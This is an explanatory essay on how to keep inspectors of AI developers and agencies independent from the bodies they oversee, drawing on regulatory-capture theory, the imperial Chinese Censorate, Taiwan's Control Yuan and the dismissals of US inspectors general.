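# Protecting the independence of AI oversight inspectors from the bodies they watch

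## What an inspector's independence consists of

An inspector is a person or organisation entitled to examine another body and report the findings, without running that body. Tax auditors, weapons inspectors and outside testers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are all inspectors. AI inspectors examine the government agencies that use or regulate AI and the companies that develop it, especially frontier developers, which train the most capable general models. Their work is useful only if they can report unwelcome findings without losing their jobs, budgets or access. Independence is the ability to do this, and it comes in degrees.

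AI inspection is only a few years old, so most of the evidence about how to protect inspectors comes from other fields, where emperors, legislatures and international organisations have been trying to do so for much longer.

Two parties have power over an inspector. The watched body is the company or agency under examination, which controls the documents, the staff and the machines. The patron is whoever appoints, funds or protects the inspector, such as a president, an emperor, a group of member states or a paying client. A patron can want silence too. A government whose economic plans depend on a national AI company may not want to read that the company has been careless. Sometimes the patron and the watched body are the same, or nearly so. "It's hard to keep someone honest when that someone can fire you," the law professor Michael Gilbert told the University of Virginia's Karsh Institute,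 speaking of watchdogs in the American government, where the president can remove most of the officials who audit his own agencies.

An inspector can also gain independence from government by relying on industry, or the reverse. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, discuss a finding by the political scientist Martino Maggetti, who expected regulators to be less independent in countries where business and government work closely together and found the opposite. One explanation is that regulators with friends in industry can more easily ignore ministers. That kind of independence from ministers doesn't help anyone who wants the industry inspected.

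### Removal and capture

An inspector can lose independence through removal or capture. Removal covers dismissal, abolition of the office, budget cuts and exclusion from the place under inspection. A captured inspector stays in post but comes to serve the interests of the watched body or the patron instead of the public purpose of the inspection. Removal tends to leave traces, such as a dismissal letter or a locked door, but capture can happen without any formal act.

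Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, list the ways an industry can win over the officials who supervise it. Bribes are possible but uncommon. The hope of a later job with the firm or its lawyers is much more common. Officials can also be swayed by personal friendships and by the wish for a quiet life, which a firm can indulge by not criticising the agency in public. The firm can also work through politicians who have influence over the agency, so that the pressure reaches the inspector from the patron's side. For inspectors, the list should also include dependence on the watched body for information and gratitude to the patron who appointed them.

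The theory of capture developed around regulators, who make rules as well as inspect. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and shape it for their benefit. He cited the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened the railroads most on short hauls, and states with short average rail hauls tended to set tighter limits. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of payload if they served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Although the idea of "regulatory capture" is now associated with Stigler, his article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

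Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. Under their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured when it is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They give the example of an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would increasingly share the railroads' views as it grew older. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that Olney expected them to. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. They say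 most regulation probably suffers from a weak form, which makes it less useful than it could be, while the strong form, which leaves the public worse off on balance, is rarer.

For inspectors, the word has to cover more than that definition allows. An inspector can serve a patron as well as an industry, and can come to do so without anyone intending it. An examiner who has spent five years among a company's engineers, and knows the company through what they chose to show her, may honestly see things their way. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) suggests that ambition can also have this effect without anyone planning it. Officials shape their work to impress the people who may hire them next, so lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission stress the legal side of a case and economists the economic side. The point about evidence still holds under the wider definition, so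 an inspector's friendships and former employers justify only a closer look.

### Six protections

Rules that protect inspectors differ enormously in detail, but nearly all of them concern one of six things.

*Appointment and tenure* covers who chooses the inspector, for how long, and on what grounds the inspector can be removed. For-cause protection limits the threat of dismissal by allowing it only for stated faults such as neglect or misconduct. A single long, non-renewable term also weakens any sense of debt to the appointer, since the inspector has no second term to earn.

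The *reporting line* is the person or body that receives an inspector's findings and may direct the work. It matters because an intermediary can suppress a report without acting against its author. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes an arrangement with such an intermediary at OpenAI in 2024. An internal team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case up to the company's leadership and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members, and the company's framework did not protect them from removal. The board, which was supposed to be a check on the chief executive, therefore got its information from people he had chosen.

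*Money* can threaten an inspector's independence in two ways. A funder can cut the inspector's budget, and a watched body that pays the inspector's fee can make it grateful or nervous. A pooled levy, collected from all the watched bodies under a rule and paid out by someone else, addresses the dependence on a single payer. It gives less protection against a legislature that controls the total.

*Access* means a right to enter, read documents, examine systems and question staff without asking permission each time. It guards against inspectors being shut out and, less obviously, against their seeing only what the watched body selects.

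A right of *publication* lets the inspector publish without anyone's approval. Neither party can then bury the findings, and removing the inspector becomes riskier because a dismissal after a published report looks like retaliation.

*Staff rules* are meant to prevent capture. They include limits on gifts and investments, rotation between sites, and a cooling-off period during which former inspectors may not work for bodies they inspected.

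Jamison's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (2026), which is about American regulatory commissions, describes independence as a bundle of such features on a continuum and argues that when one weakens, others should make up for it. That seems right within limits. Publication can partly make up for weak tenure, but nothing on the list can replace access, because an inspector without it has nothing to report, however secure their job.

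### On paper and in practice

All six can be written into a statute and still fail in practice. Political scientists therefore distinguish formal independence, which they read from the legal text, from actual independence, which they have to infer from conduct. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) scores formal independence on items such as the length of the term, the dismissal procedure, the source of the budget and control over staff. Its indicators of actual independence include how often people move between the agency and politics or industry, who influences the budget, and whether the budget is adequate.

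Across sixteen European regulators, scores for formal and actual independence were barely related. A regression of actual on formal independence gave a slope of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and formal independence explained about 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than in law, while the Dutch telecoms regulator was more independent in law than in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

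Hanretty and Koop partly disagree. They studied regulators in seven sectors and seventeen Western European countries and found that formal independence does help determine actual independence, along with the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors who must consent before a government can act. Their study covers many more agencies, and a sample of sixteen is small enough to miss a real effect. But their measures are narrower, covering only how often an agency's chief leaves within six months of a change of government and how long chiefs stay. These figures track removal, so they cannot distinguish a fearless chief who stays for twelve years from one so obliging that no minister wants a replacement. Hanretty and Koop also deliberately exclude independence from industry.

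There is fair evidence that legal protection makes removal harder, but much less on whether it prevents capture. The law can also understate or overstate an agency's independence in practice. Hanretty and Koop note that drafters in Commonwealth countries routinely give ministers wide powers over agencies that nobody expects them to use, while politicians in other countries habitually ignore legal protections.

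### The price of silence

Capture is the harder of the two to observe, so a theory of when to expect it helps. In 1986 Tirole modelled an organisation with three tiers: a principal who wants information, a supervisor who can get it, and an agent whom the information may hurt. Two years later Laffont and Tirole applied the model to the US Congress, a regulatory agency and a monopoly.

The monopoly knows whether its costs are low or high, and Congress does not. A low-cost firm can therefore pose as a high-cost one, so Congress has to leave it some extra profit to deter this. The agency investigates and, with some probability, finds proof of the true cost. If it hands over proof that costs are low, the firm loses the extra profit, so that profit is the firm's stake in the agency's silence. A high-cost firm has nothing to hide and no such stake. The proof is hard evidence, which the agency can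 suppress but cannot forge, so the only corrupt help it can give the firm is to stay silent.

The firm will spend anything up to its stake to buy that silence, but what it spends does not arrive whole. Bribes risk prosecution, officials would sooner have cash than its value in dinners, and favours sit badly with a sense of public service. Let *S* be the firm's stake, and *c* the number of dollars the firm must spend to give the supervisor one dollar's worth of benefit. Let *R* be the extra income the supervisor gets for revealing the evidence, compared with reporting that the search found nothing. The best offer the firm can make is worth *S/c* to the supervisor, so the supervisor has no reason to sell when

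*R* ≥ *S* / *c*

In a hypothetical example, an inspector finds evidence that would delay the release of a company's new AI model, costing the company $50 million. The company can hint at a future job to discourage the inspector from reporting it. Each dollar of benefit to the inspector costs the company five dollars, because it must create a post it does not need and take on some legal and reputational risk. The company can therefore offer the inspector a benefit worth at most $10 million, so the reward for reporting must be at least $10 million.

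No salary, however generous, meets the condition. The inspector earns the same for reporting the evidence as for keeping quiet, so the salary adds nothing to *R*. Laffont and Tirole find that flat pay secures honest reports only where side-payments are impossible. A salary does help a little if the inspector might be fired for keeping quiet. Suppose the inspector expects another $3 million in pay before retirement and has a one in ten chance of being caught. The expected loss is $300,000, against an offer worth $10 million. A $10 million bounty for each adverse finding would meet the condition, but the model assumes that nobody can exaggerate the evidence. That is rarely true in practice, and a bounty that size would encourage inspectors to exaggerate.

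The other two terms, the company's stake and the cost of a side-payment, are easier to change. If a finding led to a shorter, staged delay costing the company $5 million, the required reward would drop from $10 million to $1 million. It would also drop to $1 million if a cooling-off period and closer scrutiny raised the company's cost from five dollars to fifty for each dollar the inspector receives. With both changes, the required reward would be $100,000, and the $300,000 the inspector would lose if caught would be enough. Adding a second inspector who might well find the same evidence also lowers the stake, because the first inspector's silence is then worth less to the company.

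Both remedies have drawbacks. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress reduces the stake by giving firms weaker incentives to cut costs, which lowers efficiency even though no bribe is ever paid in equilibrium. Tirole's more general remedy is to rely more on fixed rules and less on what officials know, which wastes some of their knowledge. Some stakes should not be reduced at all, because a dangerous model should face a long delay. Restrictions on later employment are hard to enforce and keep expertise out of an industry that is short of it.

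The model also assumes that the principal wants the truth, which Laffont and Tirole themselves call an oversimplification. If the principal instead dismisses inspectors for unwelcome reports, *R* becomes negative, and the watched body need not offer anything for silence. A high salary then does harm, because the inspector has more to lose by reporting. Secure tenure and a secure budget bring *R* back to zero, and staff rules raise *c*. Access and money for investigation raise the chance that the inspector finds evidence in the first place, which Laffont and Tirole take as given. A watched body that can lower that chance has no need to buy silence.

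Three kinds of inspector examine AI developers in late 2026. Outside evaluators work at a company's invitation, sometimes alongside its staff, and the company can stop inviting them. American state laws have begun to require audits, so it matters who picks and pays the auditors. The United States, Britain and the European Union have their own testing bodies, whose staff depend less on developers' goodwill and more on that of the politicians above them.

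## The imperial Chinese censorate

For more than two thousand years, Chinese emperors employed officials to find fault with other officials. English-speaking historians call them censors and their office the Censorate, though their job was not to censor books. Translators took the word from ancient Rome, where censors counted the citizens and watched over public morals. Charles Hucker, the American historian best known for studying the institution, thought the comparison misleading, and Guy notes in *Heard on the Wind* (2021) that the Chinese officials had no part in any census.

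Chinese censors had two tasks, impeachment and remonstrance. Impeachment meant writing to the emperor to accuse an official of wrongdoing, which opened a case but did not settle it. Remonstrance meant telling the emperor what he ought to do or stop doing. Different officials performed the two tasks in earlier dynasties, but the same officials did both in later ones. The emperor was therefore both the censors' patron and, when they remonstrated, the person they were inspecting.

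The title *yushi*, usually translated as "censor", appears in oracle-bone inscriptions, which are among the oldest Chinese writing. Under the Qin dynasty (221–207 BC), its holders supervised the administration of a newly united empire. The major dynasties that followed kept some version of the office until the last one, the Qing, fell in 1912. Over that time, emperors tried many of the measures that people now propose for protecting inspectors, but they never gave an inspector a legal defence against the emperor.

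### Small officials over great ones

The Han dynasty (202 BC – AD 220) governed through commanderies, large districts whose administrators held the rank of "two thousand bushels", a measure of salary in grain. In 106 BC Emperor Wu grouped the commanderies into thirteen regions and assigned each an inspector, or *cishi*, with a rank of only six hundred bushels. The inspector toured his region and reported to the capital.

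An inspector could investigate only six matters. One was whether powerful local families held more land than the law allowed and bullied their neighbours. The other five concerned the commandery administrators: whether they ignored edicts and exploited the people for private gain, punished and killed unjustly, filled posts with favourites, let their sons and brothers take advantage of the family's position, or took bribes from local magnates. This limit protected the administrators from interference and kept the inspectors from drifting into running the commanderies.

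Late in the first century BC two senior ministers, Zhai Fangjin and He Wu, complained that letting minor officials judge great ones upset the proper order. The court agreed and replaced the inspectors with high-ranking governors. A few years later another minister, Zhu Bo, argued for reversing the change. He said the inspectors had worked hard because they had low rank and could expect large rewards, while governors, who already had high rank, would mostly protect their own positions. The court brought the inspectors back, dropped them again, and restored them in AD 42.

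The system ended because the inspectors' job grew. Over the following century they acquired permanent headquarters and staffs, and some led troops against rebels. In 188, with revolts spreading, the court began sending out senior officials as governors who controlled soldiers as well as civil administration. With armies and treasuries of their own, these governors no longer functioned as inspectors. Several turned their provinces into private domains, and the dynasty collapsed into civil war.

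The best-known defence of the original design comes from Gu Yanwu, a seventeenth-century scholar who lived through the fall of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). In *日知錄* (the *Record of Daily Learning*), Gu held that giving inspectors low rank but great authority lets junior and senior officials check one another and ties the provinces to the capital. He thought that mediocre high-ranking governors wait quietly for promotion, while strong ones seize territory. He also thought inspectors should serve shorter terms than administrators. A magistrate needs years in one place to do any good, but an inspector who stays for years grows fond of the people he inspects, and they stop taking him seriously. He therefore preferred the one-year tours of the Ming to the Han arrangement. Modern regulators rotate their resident inspectors for similar reasons.

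Gu's case for low rank fits the earlier point that a high salary gives inspectors more to lose by reporting. According to Guy, Hucker explains the low rank of censors in later dynasties the same way, saying that emperors and officials feared a man who had risen far would love his position more than his principles. But an ambitious young inspector also has a great deal to gain, and under every dynasty the emperor was the one who could give it to him. Low rank therefore made censors bolder toward ministers but also tied them more closely to the emperor.

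### Keeping ministers away from the censors

Many protections that later dynasties added concerned the influence of senior ministers, who were the most important people for censors to inspect and the best placed to interfere with them.

One protection for censors was a looser standard of evidence. Bribery leaves few witnesses, and a junior official who accuses a minister on an informant's word puts both himself and the informant at risk. From the fifth and sixth centuries, rulers encouraged censors to collect *fengwen*, "things heard on the wind", such as folk songs and street talk about the government. The legal code of the Tang dynasty (618–907) made it a crime to accuse anyone without a source. Under the Song (960–1279), Guy writes, censors alone were exempt from that rule. They could pass on a rumour and leave others to find out whether it was true.

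The exemption made it easier for censors to report misconduct, but also to invent it. In Laffont and Tirole's model of the bribed supervisor, evidence can be hidden but not forged, whereas hearsay is easy to make up. Song politicians argued over the privilege, and later rulers tightened and loosened it. By 1679 a Qing censor could still make a charge based on rumour, but he could himself be impeached if it proved false.

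Song emperors also tried to keep chief ministers from choosing censors by reserving the appointments for themselves and barring ministers from nominating their own relatives or protégés. Other rules penalized censors who submitted nothing for too long. None of these rules restrained a minister who had the emperor's full confidence. In the twelfth century, the chief councillor Qin Gui got his followers into the Censorate and used them to drive out his opponents.

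The founder of the Ming abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 and rebuilt the Censorate soon afterwards. Its investigating censors had provinces in their titles but could take up cases anywhere. Some went out each year as regional inspectors, checking accounts, reviewing prisoners and receiving complaints. They outranked almost none of the officials they inspected. A tour lasted a year, and an inspector could not tour his home province, where family and old friends would have expected favours. He sent his written submissions, called memorials, to the emperor without going through the provincial hierarchy.

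Alongside the Censorate, the Ming had six Offices of Scrutiny, one for each ministry. Their officials, the supervising secretaries, read the documents passing between the throne and the ministries, checked whether the ministries carried out their orders, and could send an edict back if they thought it improper or badly drafted. *明代の六科給事中の任用について* (城井 1987), a study of how the court filled these posts, calls the Offices a main pillar of Ming supervision beside the Censorate. The secretaries could comment on any question of government, not just those involving the ministry they watched. Contemporaries called both them and the censors "speaking officials".

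A minister who won over a censor still had to worry about the supervising secretaries. They could return an edict, but the emperor could insist on it.

### A calm decade and a violent one

Hucker wrote his dissertation, *The Chinese censorate of the Ming dynasty* (1950), on the decade from 1424 to 1434. In *The Censorial System of Ming China* (1966) he compared that calm period with the years from 1620 to 1627, when a court faction destroyed many of the officials who criticised it. The comparison is useful because the formal rules for censors were broadly the same in both periods, and the main difference was who ruled and through whom.

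The earlier emperors were adults who attended to business and mostly wanted to know about misconduct. In 1428 the Xuande emperor found that the head of the Censorate, Liu Guan, was corrupt. He replaced him with Gu Zuo, an official known for honesty, who dismissed many censors as unfit. But criticising the emperor himself was still dangerous. In 1425 Xuande's father had his guards beat the scholar Li Shimian so badly over a critical memorial that Li barely survived.

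The Tianqi emperor came to the throne in 1620, aged about fifteen, and took little interest in government. He left much of it to Wei Zhongxian, a palace eunuch and an ally of the emperor's former wet nurse. Wei came to control the secret police, and his associates handled the paperwork between the emperor and the officials. Censors still had the right to address the emperor directly, but their memorials now passed through Wei, the person they most needed to accuse.

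In 1624 Yang Lian, a deputy head of the Censorate, wrote a memorial charging Wei with twenty-four crimes, among them usurping the emperor's authority, driving out senior ministers and causing deaths within the palace. Yang planned to present it in person at a court audience, but the court cancelled the audience. Afraid that word would leak, he sent the memorial through the usual channel. One of Wei's fellow eunuchs read it to the emperor and left out the worst parts. The emperor rebuked Yang. Dozens of officials wrote in Yang's support, and one of them, Wan Jing, died after a beating at court.

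By the end of the year Yang had lost his post. In 1625 Wei's agents arrested him along with Zuo Guangdou, another senior censor, and several of their allies. The agents accused them of taking bribes from a disgraced general and tortured them to extract confessions. Yang and Zuo both died in prison that summer. Wei's men had used the censors' own method, an accusation of corruption, against them, and the censors had no more protection from it than other officials did.

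Some censors sided with Wei. Cui Chengxiu, a censor facing punishment after a superior exposed his corruption on a provincial tour, begged Wei for protection and became one of his chief helpers in the purge. Yang and Zuo belonged to a party, the Donglin movement, whose members saw politics as a struggle between upright men and petty ones. That conviction gave Yang his courage, but it also let officials outside the movement read his accusations as attacks by a rival faction.

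After the emperor died in 1627, his successor turned on Wei, who killed himself, but the accusations continued. *Three Impeachments* (2024), R. Kent Guy's book on the early Qing Censorate, describes how the censor Huang Zongchang impeached more than a hundred of the dead eunuch's followers. Others later impeached Huang, partly in revenge, and he retired. Because standards of evidence were loose and there was no impartial court, officials on each side could use impeachment to remove their opponents, and observers could not reliably tell an inspector's report from a partisan's.

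### The Qing emperors take control

The Manchu rulers of the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) believed that quarrelling censors had helped to bring down the Ming, and they gave the emperor control over every stage of an impeachment. In Guy's account of the procedure, the censor sent a sealed statement of the facts, but the law barred him from investigating without authorisation, so he had no means of proving the case. The emperor decided how serious the charge was and whether to appoint a committee, usually of up to three people, to establish the facts. If he accepted their findings, he referred the case to a ministry, which recommended a penalty that he often reduced.

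The Yongzheng emperor, who came to the throne in 1722, merged the Offices of Scrutiny into the Censorate. He and his father, the Kangxi emperor, also built up a system of secret memorials, in which chosen officials wrote to the emperor privately and he returned the same sheets with his comments in red ink. Governors could now report on their colleagues without the Censorate or the ministries knowing. The system gave the emperor many more informants and made him less dependent on any one of them. It also made public criticism less important, since his best information now arrived in private.

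The career of Guo Xiu, the best-known censor of the dynasty, shows how much a censor depended on the emperor's mood. Guo was a blunt county magistrate who had once knocked a superior's agent into a canal for demanding a kickback. In December 1686 he was one of thirty-six candidates examined for promotion. *Three Impeachments* reconstructs the discussion from the court diary. The emperor distrusted the first choice of his grand secretaries, the senior officials who drafted his edicts. They eventually put forward Guo, who had ranked outside the top twenty, because a respected governor had recommended him. One of the grand secretaries present was Mingzhu, the most powerful minister of the day, whom Guo would accuse just over a year later.

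The Kangxi emperor had begun to suspect that his ministers were controlling what he heard. When a junior official at the astronomical bureau wrote in 1687 that the court was closed to opinions from below, Mingzhu assured the emperor that it was not. That autumn the emperor announced that censors could again make accusations on hearsay, since nobody who takes a bribe will admit it. Mingzhu objected that this would bring back the factional fighting of the late Ming. He had an interest in opposing the change, but his objection had some basis, since eight years earlier the emperor had condemned censors for hiding private grudges behind rumour. On Guy's reading, the emperor seems to have changed his position on hearsay according to whether he wanted the censors to make accusations or keep quiet.

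The emperor now wanted accusations from his censors. Within weeks a censor named Chen Zizhi accused a provincial governor of extortion, and the emperor praised Chen and ordered his promotion at the first opportunity. In February 1688 Guo accused Jin Fu, who directed the Yellow River works, of wasting millions and seizing farmland. The emperor asked Guo in front of the court whether his memorial named any courtiers who meddled in river business. It did not, but within days Guo submitted another, which accused Mingzhu of altering the emperor's orders as he wrote them up, selling appointments, sharing the river money and controlling which censors got which cases. A year later Guo accused three scholars who tutored and advised the emperor in his private study of selling their influence.

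The emperor dismissed everyone Guo named. Guy's table of what happened next, from the dynasty's official history, is less encouraging:

| Person | Position when accused | Lost office | Returned to office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin Fu | Director of river works | 1688 | 1689 |
| Mingzhu | Grand secretary | 1688 | 1694 |
| Chen Yuanlong | Scholar in the emperor's study | 1689 | 1691 |
| Gao Shiqi | Scholar in the emperor's study | 1689 | 1694 |
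| Wang Hongxu | Scholar in the emperor's study | 1689 | 1694 |
| Guo Xiu | Censor | 1689 | 1700 |

Only Chen Huang, Jin Fu's private secretary, suffered lasting harm. He held no degree, so he had no immunity from prison, and he died in custody. Guo stayed out of office longer than any of the officials he had accused. After Guo made his third impeachment, a governor who owed his career to Mingzhu reported that Guo came from a family that had resisted the Manchu conquest. A kinsman had raised a militia, but Guo's immediate family had fled from the fighting. Other complaints also arrived, and the emperor met Guo and encouraged him to retire.

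According to Guy, the emperor reinstated these men because he needed them. Few people understood the river as well as Jin Fu did, the dynasty depended on its Manchu aristocrats, and the scholars helped it win over the Chinese elite. The emperor probably already knew much of what Guo told him. The Censorate was still useful to him because he could never be sure he knew everything, and Guo's charges appear to have been accurate. Guy concludes that the emperor valued the information above any single censor's career. Guo lost eleven years of his career even though his patron was honest, wanted the truth and acted on it.

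### How historians judge it

Guy describes two extreme views of the Censorate. Some writers have seen its members as disciplinary officers who carried out the wishes of an absolute ruler, and others have seen it as close to a democratic institution, with censors speaking for the people. Hucker rejected both views and called censors "guardians of the Confucian governmental heritage handed down from the past". Guy himself describes the censor as part political commissar, part ombudsman and part moralist.

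On the more generous view, custom gave censors some independence that no statute recorded. Officials and emperors both believed that a good ruler keeps channels for criticism open, so an emperor who dismissed a censor damaged his own reputation. This helps explain why officials kept writing memorials that could ruin them, and why Yang Lian is remembered as a model of loyalty and Wei as a tyrant.

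Guy nevertheless adds vulnerability to Hucker's list of the office's traits. No law protected censors from the kind of charges they brought against others. Custom restrained emperors who cared about their reputation, but it did not restrain a boy emperor who cared more about other pursuits, or the eunuch who spoke in his name. Defenders can fairly reply that most of the work was routine inspection of lesser officials, which leaves less trace than the famous martyrdoms. They can add that it probably stopped a good deal of petty abuse across the empire, though nobody can measure how much. Guy finds that Qing censors took little part in high politics outside a handful of episodes. The emperors had prevented another wave of accusations largely by making accusations rare.

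The evidence is fairly clear that low rank, short tours, service away from home, direct reporting and a second body of critics all helped censors check officials, including some very powerful ones. But these safeguards all depended on the emperor, so they failed together when he did not want to hear what the censors had found or when someone else controlled what reached him.

### Taiwan's Control Yuan

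Sun Yat-sen, who became the first president of the Chinese republic in 1912, admired the Censorate and wanted to free it from the ruler by making it a separate branch of government. Taiwan's constitution still includes that branch, the Control Yuan. According to *The Cost of Government Deadlock*, from USALI, a New York institute for the study of Asian law, the Control Yuan can censure and impeach officials, audit state agencies and receive citizens' complaints. The president nominates its twenty-nine members, who serve six-year terms, and the legislature must approve them.

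Fixed terms give these members a security that no imperial censor had, and that the many modern watchdogs whom a head of government can dismiss at will also lack. But all twenty-nine terms end on the same day, so opponents who cannot remove the members can refuse to replace them. According to the Taiwan Politics Database, the Control Yuan stopped operating from February 2005 to July 2008 after the legislature repeatedly rejected the president's list. The next gap was partial. The term that began in August 2014 started with only eighteen members, and the Control Yuan (2018) reported that the other eleven won approval in January 2018.

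In 2026 the opposition parties held a majority in the legislature and wanted the Control Yuan abolished. Taipei Times (2026) reported in April that the larger party, the Kuomintang, had called it a tool of the ruling party and that both parties had refused to suggest candidates. In June the smaller Taiwan People's Party promised to vote against every nominee and cut the Control Yuan's budget to the legal minimum, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). The ruling Democratic Progressive Party has also long favoured abolition, but by amending the constitution.

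The terms of the Control Yuan's members ran out on 31 July. By early September it had stopped publishing civil servants' property declarations (Lin, Chen and Chin, *KMT and TPP caucuses slam the Control Yuan*, 2026). The opposition parties blamed the Control Yuan, while its officials blamed the lack of members. On 29 September the legislature voted down all 27 of President Lai Ching-te's nominees (Focus Taiwan, *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees*, 2026).

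## United States inspectors general and the president's power to remove them

The president can dismiss most American inspectors general at any time, although the thousands of auditors and investigators in their offices stay from one administration to the next. Members of Taiwan's Control Yuan, by contrast, keep their seats until their terms end, and problems arise when the legislature refuses to fill those seats again.

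An inspector general heads an office inside a federal agency. The office audits the agency's spending, investigates fraud and misconduct, and reports to the agency's head and Congress. More than seventy federal bodies have one. Inspectors general can also examine how an agency buys AI systems, uses them or regulates the companies that make them.

### How the 1978 act works

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after a series of fraud scandals in federal programmes. Agencies already employed auditors, but many worked for the officials whose programmes they audited. The act put each large agency's auditors and investigators in one office under an inspector general.

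The president nominates the inspector general and the Senate votes on the nomination. The act requires the president to choose candidates for their integrity and their ability in fields such as accounting, auditing and investigation, regardless of political affiliation. No independent panel vets the candidates, so only the Senate can enforce that rule.

The inspector general is under the "general supervision" of the agency's head or deputy head and takes no orders from anyone else. An assistant secretary whose programme is under audit therefore has no authority over the auditor. Even the head may not stop an audit, investigation or subpoena. In a few departments, including Defense and Justice, the head can block some work for reasons such as national security, but must then tell Congress. The act also bars agencies from putting inspectors general in charge of programmes, which guards against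 the growth in duties that ended the Han inspectors' usefulness.

Inspectors general have a right to all of their agency's records. They can also subpoena documents from contractors and other outsiders, though most can't compel an outsider to testify. Twice a year they send a report to the agency's head, who has thirty days to pass it to Congress and may add comments but not change the text. When an inspector general finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, they report it to the head at once, and the head must send that report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general rarely send these "seven-day letters" and mostly just threaten to send one when an agency is stalling.

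These rules gave the inspector a second audience that the agency could not cut off, but much less protection against removal. The president could dismiss an inspector general for any reason, as long as he gave that reason to both houses of Congress. Yet according to Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?*, Senator Thomas Eagleton told colleagues during the debate on the bill that independence was the inspectors' "most important" characteristic.

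In 1988 Congress added a second kind of inspector general at smaller bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agency's own head or board appoints these inspectors and can remove them, so their jobs depend on the agency they watch. Congress later reduced this risk at agencies with boards by requiring two-thirds of the members to agree in writing to a removal. The Postal Service's inspector general is the best protected of this group, with a seven-year term during which the governors can remove the inspector only for cause.

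### Notice, reasons and records, 1981 to 2022

Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general, about fifteen people, when he took office in January 1981. His press secretary said the president wanted replacements meaner than junkyard dogs. Members of both parties objected that he was treating the posts as political spoils, and Reagan reappointed several of those he had dismissed. George H. W. Bush asked the inspectors general to resign in 1989 but backed down after similar protests. For the next three decades incoming presidents left them in place, although the act did not require it.

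In 2008 Congress turned part of this custom into law with the Inspector General Reform Act, which required the president to give Congress written reasons at least thirty days before removing or transferring an inspector general. An earlier House bill would also have given inspectors general seven-year terms and allowed their removal only for cause, but Congress dropped both provisions.

The new notice rule soon proved weak. Gerald Walpin was inspector general of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs the volunteer programme AmeriCorps. He had investigated the misuse of a grant by a charity once led by Kevin Johnson, the mayor of Sacramento and a supporter of Barack Obama. In June 2009 a White House lawyer telephoned Walpin and gave him about an hour to resign. He refused. Obama suspended him on full pay and wrote to Congress that he no longer had the fullest confidence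 in him. After senators from both parties complained that this explained nothing, the White House gave more details, including that Walpin had seemed confused at a board meeting. Walpin sued, and in 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him. The judges held that Obama's first letter gave sufficient reasons and that a paid suspension did not count as removal. A president could therefore suspend an inspector general immediately and satisfy the notice rule with a one-sentence explanation.

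The next dispute was about access to records. For several years FBI lawyers had withheld certain files from the Justice Department's inspector general. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, largely sided with the FBI. It concluded that the inspector general's right to "all" records did not override separate laws on wiretaps, grand juries and credit reports. He would therefore need permission from the department he was inspecting for some of his work. Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which gives inspectors general access to all agency records unless a statute expressly limits an inspector general's access. The act settled the legal question, but agencies could still be slow to hand over records.

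In 2020 Donald Trump dismissed two confirmed inspectors general. Michael Atkinson, who covered the intelligence agencies, had alerted Congress to the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Steve Linick, at the State Department, had been investigating Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's conduct. Trump's letters to Congress repeated Obama's sentence about the fullest confidence almost word for word. He also replaced three acting inspectors general. One was Glenn Fine at the Defense Department, whom his fellow inspectors had just chosen to lead oversight of pandemic spending. Fine lost that post too, because he could not hold it without the acting one. Just Security counts at least twenty-five actions in Trump's first term that encroached on inspectors' independence.

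Congress tried to close these gaps in 2022 with the Securing Inspector General Independence Act. The act requires the president to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general, and limits his power to suspend one during the thirty-day notice period. It also limits acting appointments to people who already work in an inspector general's office, so that a president cannot fill a vacancy with a political aide.

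### The dismissals of January 2025

On the evening of 24 January 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, the White House dismissed about seventeen inspectors general. The dismissal messages were two sentences long and cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed, *Storch v. Hegseth*. The White House had given Congress no notice and no reasons for the individual dismissals. The agencies then cut off the inspectors' devices, network accounts and building passes.

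Eight of the fired inspectors general sued, led by Robert Storch of the Defense Department. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. According to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025), she reasoned that reinstatement requires irreparable harm, and the plaintiffs had lost only the thirty days that proper notice would have given them. If she restored them, the president could send Congress the notice and remove them a month later. The remedy was limited because the act protected them so weakly, and a guaranteed seven-year term would have given the judge a much larger loss to weigh.

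Reyes put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a case about the FTC. In July 2026, after that decision, she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The government argues that the act's limits are unconstitutional, a question she had not needed to decide.

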